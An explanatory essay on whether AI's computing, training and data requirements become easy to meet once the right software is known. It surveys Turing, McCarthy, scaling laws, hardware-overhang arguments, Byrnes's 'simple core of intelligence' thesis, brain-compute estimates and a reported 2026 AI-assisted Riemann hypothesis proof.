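# Whether Hardware and Learning Requirements Follow Easily Once the Right Software Is Known in AI Development

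## What the claim says and where it comes from

An artificial intelligence needs a program, a machine to run it on and, if the program learns, something to learn from. Since the middle of the twentieth century, many researchers have held that the program is the hard part, and that once someone knows the right software (the model design, the learning rule and the training procedure), enough computing power and training experience will be comparatively easy to supply. Forecasts of AI depend heavily on whether they are right, because if they are, a general machine intelligence could appear soon after the decisive idea, on computers that already exist. Otherwise, researchers could know the idea for decades and still be waiting for bigger machines or more data.

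Alan Turing gave the view its classic form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he argued that getting a computer to pass as human in a typed conversation, a test he called the imitation game, was "mainly one of programming". He thought engineering would also have to advance, but was unlikely to fall short. Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end and thought most of the space was probably used for visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if satisfactory play needed more than 10⁹ digits, at any rate against a blind opponent. That is 125 megabytes, half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained and some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he was using, although he considered 10⁷ digits practicable with existing techniques. He was less concerned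 about speed, because electronic parts already worked about a thousand times faster than the nerve cells he compared them with, which left room for inefficiency.

Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might write the full program if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker way, so he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program, and he assumed "as a first approximation" that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He presented these ideas as conjecture and said he had no very convincing positive arguments for them.

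In a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing was more cautious about hardware than he had been a year earlier. He said that existing machines might well be fast enough to imitate a brain but probably lacked the storage, and that the job would probably need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester machine. He compared the programmer to a man on a desert island trying to write a treatise on family life on Mars. The man is short of paper, which is a technical or financial difficulty, but he also has no idea what to write, a kind of difficulty Turing called more fundamental.

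The founders of the field held the same view. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but named as the major obstacle "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". John McCarthy still held this view half a century later. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that in his opinion the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough to be intelligent "if only we knew how to program them", though he acknowledged that others wanted much faster machines as well as new ideas. He also argued that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its designers do not yet understand the mechanisms that would do the task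 efficiently. He therefore expected chess programs eventually to play at human level with far less computation.

### Training, running and how researchers count the cost

Most present AI systems are learning machines in roughly Turing's sense, although they are not taught the way a child is. A model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, inside a fixed arithmetical structure. The parameters start as random values. A training program shows the model examples, which for a language model are usually passages of text whose next word it must predict. The program measures the error in the predictions, called the loss, calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce it, changes them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Inference is running the trained model on new input to calculate an output, without changing the parameters. The developer pays for training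 once per model and for inference at every use.

The unit of account is the FLOP, one operation such as an addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. A machine's speed is the number of FLOP it performs each second, FLOP/s. "Compute" usually means a total number of FLOP, as it does in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). For language models a common approximation, which *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also uses, is

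C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 10²¹ FLOP. A high-end gaming graphics card of 2022, at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, would need some 140 days at full speed. Running the same model costs only about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The card could do the arithmetic for one token in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, although moving the parameters in and out of memory would slow it down. The formula also ties the hardware requirement to the learning requirement: with this kind of software, a model of a given size that needs twice the data needs twice the training compute.

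How much better a model becomes with more compute is the subject of scaling laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α).

Here L is the loss, L∞ is a floor that the loss cannot go below however much compute is used, A is a constant, and α is an exponent that sets how quickly the excess over the floor shrinks. In many language-model experiments the exponent is small. Suppose that α is 0.05, the floor is 2.0 and some amount of compute gives a loss of 3.0. Ten times the compute brings the loss to about 2.89, and a hundred times to about 2.79. Halving the excess, to reach 2.5, takes about a million times the original compute. These curves are empirical fits. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that, for models of fixed size trained on varying amounts of data, power-law curves fitted with 50 to 100 times less squared error than exponential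 ones. Extrapolating from the fits is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* fitted a standard formula to small training runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times the compute, and the predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew.

A scaling law describes one recipe, so researchers compare recipes using the compute-equivalent gain. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, then add the improvement and measure again. They then estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would have needed to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C, so an improvement that raises performance as much as five times the training compute would has a gain of 5.

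A single number conceals a complication. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function f(C): the new method, given compute C/f(C), matches the old method given C. If the old method's excess loss is A · C^(−α), the new method's is B · C^(−β), and both have the same floor, a line of algebra gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

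When the exponents are equal, the power of C drops out and the gain is the same for a student and for a large company. When the new method's exponent is larger, the gain grows with compute. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.06, every millionfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten. In a newsletter essay, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, plots capability against compute. An improvement of the first kind shifts the line sideways, and one of the second kind tilts it. The distinction matters for the old claim because better software can't easily replace huge machines if it needs them to deliver its full gain.

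Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per unit of data or experience. Turing noticed that teaching only by rewards and punishments limits it, because the pupil can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so he wanted other channels of instruction. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a compressed copy of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. The 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT itself, which had to be trained first.

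### Three claims in one

Turing and McCarthy's position contains at least three claims, and a person can consistently accept one and reject another. The first is that the right software, once known, would run on modest hardware. McCarthy's remark about the computers of the 1970s and Turing's figure of 10⁹ are most naturally read as claims of this kind. The second is that modest hardware would also be enough to train the system. The third is that the system would need only a modest amount of data or experience to learn, such as a human childhood.

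Neither man gave a figure for training compute, and Turing hardly needed one, because he pictured a child machine that learns as it runs, at a pupil's pace. Training such a machine takes about as much computation as operating it for the length of its schooling. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks that one gaming graphics card would probably run a human-level system, compares training with running in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Raising a newborn into a competent engineer of twenty takes about 20 times the computation that the engineer's brain performs in a year of work. For AI, he cites an estimate by the writer Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolated from large language models, that puts the same ratio at several hundred million, about ten million times higher. If the human ratio applies to AI, a system that needs little computation to run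 also needs fairly little to train. If Karnofsky's estimate applies, a system could run on a home computer although only a handful of organisations in the world could afford to produce it.

### What "known" can mean

Knowing the right software can mean that somebody has published the central idea or that somebody has a complete recipe that works, and getting from the idea to the recipe can take a lot of work. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, dates from 2017. In 2026 Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, were still working out two of its settings for a European language-model project: the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and the batch size (the amount of text processed before each adjustment). They trained models of six sizes, from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion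 tokens of text, using combinations of five learning rates and seven batch sizes and skipping unpromising ones. In their formula, the best batch size depends on both model size and quantity of data. Of three earlier formulas they list, one uses only model size and two use only data. They tested their own formulas on the largest model, which they had left out of the fitting, and the predictions missed the estimated best learning rate by 28% on average and the best batch size by 10%.

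None of this is in the central idea, and finding it out took a lot of computer time. But Ajroldi and colleagues released their models and measurements, so the next group can start from their results. The resources needed to get a method working are therefore weak evidence of the resources needed to repeat it, and the reverse holds too.

The date of the estimate matters as much, because the first working version of a system is usually wasteful and engineers then spend years making it more efficient. Byrnes asks about hardware three years after the method has become widely known. He mentions the rival opinion that only the first systems matter, and those may barely run on the largest computers available. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, goes much further in a remark that Byrnes quotes. Yudkowsky would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got general intelligence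 onto a home computer from 1995, but he did not know whether coming close would take a hundred years or a thousand. Even if such a forecast is correct, we cannot infer from it what machine the first general intelligence will run on.

These distinctions affect the three claims differently. Later optimisation can lower the running requirement the most, because engineers can distil or trim a model that already works. Training depends more on having the recipe, because a group with only the central idea must pay for its failed runs as well as the successful one. The learning requirement may depend on which data to use and in what proportions, a part of the recipe that nobody publishes. A later group that trains its model on an existing model's outputs also benefits from experience that the first group had to gather.

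### What would count as evidence

McCarthy's rule of inference makes the claim hard to test. If heavy computation always shows that the designers lack understanding, then no amount of hardware can count as evidence against the view that the right software would need little. A fair test would start with a specific method and establish when its central idea and its working recipe became available, then set a level of ability and measure what the method needed to reach it. "Modest" also needs a definition, and a reasonable one is what an ordinary laboratory could buy at the time. By that standard, McCarthy's remark implies a hardware overhang of about thirty years, meaning that far more computing power existed than the right program would have used.

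The running claim gains support if a system with the stated ability works on a small or old machine, or if the inference compute needed for a fixed ability keeps falling after the method becomes widely known. It loses support if, after years of optimisation by many competing groups, running the system still takes far more compute than an ordinary laboratory can afford, or if the ability disappears whenever engineers shrink the model below a certain size.

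For training, strong evidence for the claim would be a small group reproducing a known system from scratch, on a small budget, soon after publication. The group must not have trained on the original's outputs, or its reported costs will leave out the cost of training the original. Large compute-equivalent gains at small scale would also support the claim. Evidence against it would be a method whose central idea was published years earlier but began to work only when budgets had grown a thousandfold, or a series of improvements whose gains nearly vanish on small machines.

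The learning claim predicts that a machine with the right software will reach adult or professional skill with roughly as much experience as a person needs. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, needed far more. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* reports that it first imitated 971,000 human games (about 18.5 years of continuous play if a game lasts ten minutes) and then played against itself for 60,000 years of game time to reach the top league, at least a thousand times what a professional could play in a lifetime. A defender of the claim can apply McCarthy's rule again and answer that AlphaStar had the wrong software, but this is convincing only if someone can point to software that does better. Such cases are also hard to interpret because a computer generates self-play experience for itself, so cheap enough hardware makes even 60,000 years of it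 easy to supply. Cheaper hardware does not do the same for conversations with people or laboratory experiments.

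## Arguments that intelligence has a simple core that needs little computing

AlphaStar may have needed 60,000 years of play because it had the wrong software, and Steven Byrnes points to the human brain as an example of better software. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet, and that finding it would lead to superintelligence with very little computing power and very little further research. He uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

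### From the cortex to a gaming card

Byrnes regards the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The cortex has something like 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of characteristic cell types and connections. On this view, one patch of cortex handles vision and another language mainly because they learn from different inputs, and a designer would need to work out the algorithm only once.

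For readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform, he has an argument about the whole brain. The genome has to hold the instructions for building the brain and the rest of the body in about 750 megabytes, which is roughly three billion letters at two bits each. Evolution also had little time to change the brain after the human line split from the chimpanzees'. Yet people with that one brain design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with survival on the African savannah. They can also learn to steer a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours, without any further evolution.

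Byrnes concludes that a compact, general learning method exists and that language models lack it. He thinks neuroscientists lack it too, because anyone with a correct and complete theory of the cortex could write a simulation able to talk, reason and run a company, and no existing simulation comes close. Some readers of his essay disagreed. One suggested that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, building a large predictive model of the world, and that today's systems lack counterparts to the brain regions beneath the cortex. If that reader is right, researchers already have much of the core, and it needs a lot of computing.

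Byrnes guesses that a system working at human level and human speed would need about one consumer gaming graphics card, both to train from scratch and to run. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022, and thinks that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system. He bases these figures on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, so they are no more reliable than estimates of the brain's computing power.

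The figures are not entirely consistent. Byrnes expects training from random connections to adult ability to take perhaps a couple of weeks. One card running the system at human speed would need twenty years to give it twenty years of experience, so a two-week run would take about 500 cards or a far more efficient program. The comparison with 2022 gives a lower number. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A thousandth of that would occupy one high-end gaming card for about a year, or 25 cards for two weeks. At a launch price of $1,600 a card, the hardware would cost roughly $40,000 to $800,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford.

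Finally, Byrnes expects superintelligence to take 0 to 30 more person-years of research, spread over two years at most, once the new kind of system does anything that looks relevant to general intelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario built around language models, allows millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes attributes the difference to how the systems learn. Developers train language models to imitate human text, which makes the models useful early but leaves it unclear how to take them beyond what people already know. A system that learned more like a child would lack that head start, and its designers would have to solve every serious problem before it was useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and go purely by playing itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes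 little more. If developers did get stuck, he thinks they could look for details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

### Whether a short program is a cheap one

The length of a program is almost no guide to its running time. A few lines of code can play noughts and crosses perfectly by trying every move, assuming that the opponent will reply as well as possible, and working backwards from the finished games. A computer can go through all 255,168 possible games in a moment. The same few lines would play perfect chess, but chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A machine that examined 10¹⁸ of them a second, without repeating any, would need about a billion times the age of the universe to finish.

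Biology has its own examples. A mouse and an elephant have genomes of similar size, but the mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons and the elephant's more than 250 billion. The genome limits how much information the design can contain. It sets no such limit on how many copies of a circuit an animal grows, or on how long the circuits run. Language models are a further case, since a textbook can describe the transformer and its training procedure in a few pages, and nearly all the expense comes from repeating simple steps on a vast amount of text. (The genome may also hold the results of a very long search by evolution, which is a question about learning requirements.)

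The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an education takes about 20 years, so at least one physical process reaches human ability with that much power and time, however complicated its design. Byrnes's claim about resource requirements could therefore be true even if the brain turned out to be full of special-purpose machinery. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years would then be too low, because people would have to find and copy that machinery. The points about the uniform cortex and the small genome bear mainly on how hard the software is to discover, and the claim about the gaming card needs separate evidence.

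In a 2018 interview, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who disagrees with Byrnes about most of this, argued that AI might need little computing, without assuming that intelligence is simple. He noted that people used to think of chess as a test of the whole intellect, yet a program much smaller than an insect's brain plays it far better than any human. He found it conceivable that a mind no larger than a crow's, if designed for science, would beat people at science as well. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes finds the chess comparison plausible, since fewer than 50 million parameters are probably enough for superhuman play and a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. But he doesn't expect much from the general idea, and guesses that leaving out things like the sense of smell would reduce the computing needed by a factor of two or so. Chess is also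 an awkward precedent, because its rules are exact and its board is small, and nobody knows how much of science resembles it.

### A chip from 1982

Yudkowsky has made stronger claims than Byrnes. Byrnes quotes his remark about a home computer from 1995, and also his claim that a superintelligence could probably write a program that ran at human level and human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, perhaps with less fine motor control. One critic replied that a system that sees in real time must do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. Video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second has about 9 million pixels a second, while a 286 could execute only one to three million instructions a second.

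Byrnes finds this objection plausible and adds one about memory. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, and he suspects the world is too complicated for a program to match a person with so little stored knowledge. The chip is also too slow for the program to work out the missing knowledge whenever it needs it. A defender of Yudkowsky can avoid the pixel objection by assuming a blind system, as Turing did when he gave his figure of 10⁹ digits. The memory objection is harder to answer, since 16 megabytes is only about an eighth of Turing's figure. It is weaker for a home computer of 1995, which might have held a gigabyte on its hard disk, although reading from the disk was slow. Byrnes found no written justification for either remark.

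### Why nobody has found it yet

The usual objection to the claim that a far better method remains undiscovered is that somebody would already have found it. Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano, who argued for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* and in a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2021. General intelligence is worth an enormous amount of money, so many people are looking for it. Somebody will have a fairly good method before anyone has an extremely good one, and will sell it and attract competitors who improve on it. Christiano therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

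Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He lists a few: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat that players took up in 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions causal inference, where experts were confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. These examples give his case limited support. Nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve suitcases, as companies now are to improve AI. Physicists turned the idea of a chain reaction into a working reactor within a decade, but that reactor took more than 300 tonnes of graphite and over 40 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide, so it is a poor precedent for cheap hardware. His best evidence remains the cortex, which works, although nobody knows how to build one.

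Another possible answer to Christiano is that few people could have tested a brain-like method at full scale until recently, which would make it less surprising that nobody succeeded. A commenter on the essay estimated that a training run with about as much computation as a human lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Anyone who gives this answer must accept that hardware was holding back the search.

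Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued for a slower transition in a comment on the essay. He said that people will have weaker, less efficient versions of the better method before anyone has a complete one. They may combine these versions with language models, so that the new method adds to existing trends instead of breaking with them. They will probably also run them on very large computers, where an inefficient version first becomes useful. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

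Byrnes had tried to answer this kind of argument in the essay. He argues that a gradual transition needs a bottleneck that lets the new systems do impressive work but keeps them below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. In his view, developers could add more artificial neurons, run them faster or make copies. In a note he added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he argues that the long series of improvements to language models, to the extent that they are real, comes from the models' dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like system would not share.

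It is disputed whether AI built on a simple core would still depend on large amounts of compute. Greenblatt expects early versions to need a lot because their designers will not yet have learned to do without it. Byrnes uses AlphaZero as his model for a quick passage through the human range, but AlphaZero had exact rules to practise with and 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its games. Greenblatt could be right about the first systems and Byrnes about how much compute is needed a few years later, in which case hardware would still determine who got there first and roughly when.

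### The case for raw computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had worked in McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford, drew the opposite lesson from the same decades of research. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he observed that computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to AI programs stayed near one million instructions per second. After 1990 that power began to double every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998. Ideas that people had written off began to work for reading text, recognising speech and driving vehicles. Moravec concluded that researchers had lacked computing power more than insight. He expected cheap hardware to come first and software to follow, which reverses Turing's order of difficulty.

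Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), reached a similar conclusion in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge of a subject into their programs, made quick gains and then stalled, while others overtook them with general methods that used cheaper computing. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, and search and self-play succeeded in Go twenty years later. Speech recognition and computer vision shifted to statistical learning in much the same way.

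Sutton partly agrees with Byrnes. He thinks the contents of minds are hopelessly complicated, and he wants researchers to build in only the simple, general methods that let a machine discover those contents itself. These methods form a simple core, but they work better with more computing. Sutton is a well-known critic of language models, so one can believe in the power of computation without endorsing the present approach.

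Neither history shows how little hardware would have been enough. Methods improved over the same years as machines, and Moravec could not separate their effects. Sutton's examples show which approach won while computing kept getting cheaper, when researchers had little reason to look for the smallest machine that would do. Both accounts still give reason to doubt that a good idea will work as soon as somebody has it, because several of the ideas were old and worked once the machines had improved.

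### The hardware overhang

In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010) asked what would follow if Moravec were right about hardware but wrong about how soon the software would come. Computers would keep getting cheaper while researchers looked for the program. By the time somebody found it, there would be a large hardware overhang, and the program's owners could immediately run it very fast or in very large numbers. A longer search would make the change more abrupt. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, a ten-year delay produces a 16-fold overhang, and McCarthy's thirty years would produce a 4,000-fold one.

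Some people have since used the idea as a reason to build general intelligence sooner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that doing so would probably mean a slower takeoff, because less unused computing power, or "overhang", would have built up. Byrnes answers in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that if one gaming card is enough, the overhang is already enormous and hurrying will do little to reduce it. By his count, people had already bought about 130,000 cards of the model he considers, mostly for gaming PCs.

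The overhang argument assumes that the program will run well on chips designed for other purposes, and that extra speed or copies will make it much more capable. It also assumes that no weaker versions come first. If weaker versions do come first, as Greenblatt expects, companies will buy up the hardware to run them, and little will be idle when the full version arrives.

The argument can hold even if training takes a lot of computation. With present methods, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so a company that spent 100 days training a model on 10¹³ tokens could use the same machines to generate 3 × 10¹³ tokens in the next 100 days. At 10 tokens a second per copy, that is about 350,000 copies running continuously, before any losses from moving data in and out of memory. So a large overhang for running a system can appear the day its training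 ends, even if the hardware for training it was very hard to get.

### Byrnes's premise and the Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes's forecast depends on a premise that he states without defending, that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever data, training or supporting software their developers add. Others have made similar bets. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who wants systems to predict a compressed description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. Byrnes (2026) repeated the premise on 4 December 2026 in *My AGI safety research*, in a passage copied from the previous year's review with minor changes. He still thinks the secret of human intelligence is a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, different from language models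 and more powerful. In June 2026 he said he regretted using the word "plateau" for his view of the models, but he still held that they may keep improving at some things and will always be bad at others that are very important. He compares them to chess engines, which get better at chess every year without getting any closer to running the world.

An algorithm that needs little computing could exist even if this premise is false, because the brain is equally efficient either way. But the premise affects the order of events. If language models reach general intelligence, people will have first built it with very large computers, and Byrnes's method will be a later way to reduce the computing needed, possibly one that the models find.

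One of the examples Byrnes used in his 2025 reply to Christiano's objection was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, so a large reward evidently doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. Byrnes also didn't think the long wait showed that the proof was complicated, since many proofs are elegant in hindsight.

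On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), people using AI had solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September.

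This is some evidence against the premise. Byrnes expected language models to help researchers as a software library or search engine does, but Alpöge describes a collaborator. He spent several weeks bringing the problem to a promising setting, and near the end Claude far outpaced him, using mathematics he had not yet mastered. Byrnes can reply that a person chose the direction, and that Lean definitively checks every step, which is feedback nobody gets when founding a company. The second reply is weaker for the task he cares about most, because a researcher can also test a new learning algorithm by training something with it.

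The prize alone had not been enough to produce the proof. It was eventually produced by a company that had spent billions on general-purpose AI, which is closer to what Christiano would have predicted.

It is harder to say whether the idea was simple. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that an earlier AI proof of a weaker result had mostly combined things people had already toyed with, and that this one looked completely different. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, summarises the proof in three sentences. Arithmetic supplies an upper bound on certain sums over primes, standard analysis turns the bound into a region where the zeta function has no zeros, and a symmetry completes the proof. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the bound, which requires several branches of advanced number theory.

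The code shrank quickly. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge had acknowledged that his code contained a lot of unnecessary material, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Even the short version builds on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that people had already written in Lean, so its line count excludes the mathematics it takes from there.

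Mathematicians are still some way from a short proof that a person can read. Rubinstein's own explanation had reached 265 pages by 22 November, and it reduces the main bound to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the hard arithmetic estimate. The proof may well become elegant, as Byrnes suggested such proofs do. For now, only an outline fits on a page, without the part that makes the proof work. The same could turn out to be true of a simple core of intelligence.

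## What the human brain suggests about hardware

Nobody can measure how much computing an undiscovered algorithm would need, so some forecasters reason from the brain. They treat it, in Epoch AI's phrase, as a "proof of concept": the brain produces human intelligence, so whatever computation it performs must be enough for that.

This reasoning puts an upper limit on the minimum hardware needed, assuming somebody has the right software. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares it to planning a bridge by studying the only other bridge on the river. Counting the old bridge's bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but a better design could use far fewer, and a team that has never built a bridge could use far more on its first attempt. The limit therefore can't be used to predict how much hardware the first working AI system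 will need.

### Counting synapses

A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike. The spike arrives at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and each synapse pushes the receiving neuron's voltage up or down by an amount called its weight. The simplest estimate of the brain's computing speed multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike.

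Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than thirty experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes the brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total. He uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, although some earlier estimates assumed about 100. He chose the lower rate mainly because of the brain's limited energy supply. One study he cites calculated that cortical neurons averaging 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells, so direct recordings may overstate the average.

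The third number is the hardest to justify. If a spike matters only because it adds a weight to a running total, one FLOP per spike is enough. Carlsmith allows up to 100, partly because the effect of a spike rises and fades over time, and one engineer had budgeted 40 FLOP for that.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method and changes the inputs.

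| Input | Carlsmith, low | Carlsmith, high | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

The thousandfold gap between Byrnes's upper figure and Carlsmith's comes from a factor of 10 in the synapse count and a factor of 100 in FLOP per spike. Byrnes thinks the higher synapse count comes from an unexplained figure in a talk and from forgetting that many neurons outside the cortex have fewer connections. He is comfortable with one FLOP per spike because, in one model he finds plausible, a neuron's branches do little more than combine signals with ANDs and ORs.

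Carlsmith also estimates the compute needed to determine whether a neuron fires, a calculation that a simulation has to repeat even when no spike arrives. A simple model of a neuron takes about 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond, or roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A classic model that tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane takes about 120 FLOP every tenth of a millisecond, or roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total. Several of the learning rules he considered would increase the compute by only a small factor, often about two. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

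Experiments have not settled which details of the brain matter, so views on this are still opinions. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

### Copying a mechanism or doing its job

Byrnes then divides by about 100 more, and says he does so without justification. He reasons that a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm would write it directly for a chip instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out. He illustrates the difference with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to reproduce the console exactly in software struggled to run the result in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. But looser emulators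 had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, generally with patches for particular games. An even more detailed program, which simulated every transistor, could not run *Pong*, a 1972 game, at full speed on the fastest computers of 2011.

The exact copy needed about 120 times the clock speed of the loose one, which is close to Byrnes's factor. The comparison supports the idea that such factors exist, but we can't infer from it how large the factor is for a brain. Even the loose emulators needed about eight times the console's own clock speed, and their programmers could find out what each instruction was supposed to do, whereas nobody has a comparable manual for the cortex.

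Estimates based on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, show the same effect. Moravec assumed that the retina's job was to detect edges and movement. He allowed 100 calculations per detection, ten detections a second and a million fibres in the optic nerve, which makes 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he estimated 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. More recent estimates use neural networks built to predict the spikes that leave the retina. Carlsmith estimates that these would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ for the brain. Some of the difference comes from work that Moravec left out, since the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. But predicting every spike is harder than seeing, and an artificial eye might not need to do it.

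### Ten gigabytes or a hundred terabytes

A fast processor is of little use if the system's knowledge does not fit in memory. Storing even one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes. The RTX 4090, the gaming card Byrnes has in mind, has 24 gigabytes.

Byrnes avoids the problem by estimating how much a person knows instead of counting synapses. He guesses that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and that it holds 100 times as much as any one person about grammar, celebrities, insects and so on. A person would then have about 1 gigabyte of such knowledge. Since roughly a tenth of the cortex seems to store it, the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. As a check, a person would fill 10 gigabytes by permanently storing 100 bits a second for 25 years, which Byrnes considers a rather high rate.

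At that size, the brain stores only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, although Carlsmith cites a study estimating that a synapse can store 4.7 bits or more. Byrnes explains the gap by arguing that the brain stores the same information many times. Each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately, while a program can use one edge detector everywhere. Synapses also do the calculating, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations might need 1,000 synapses.

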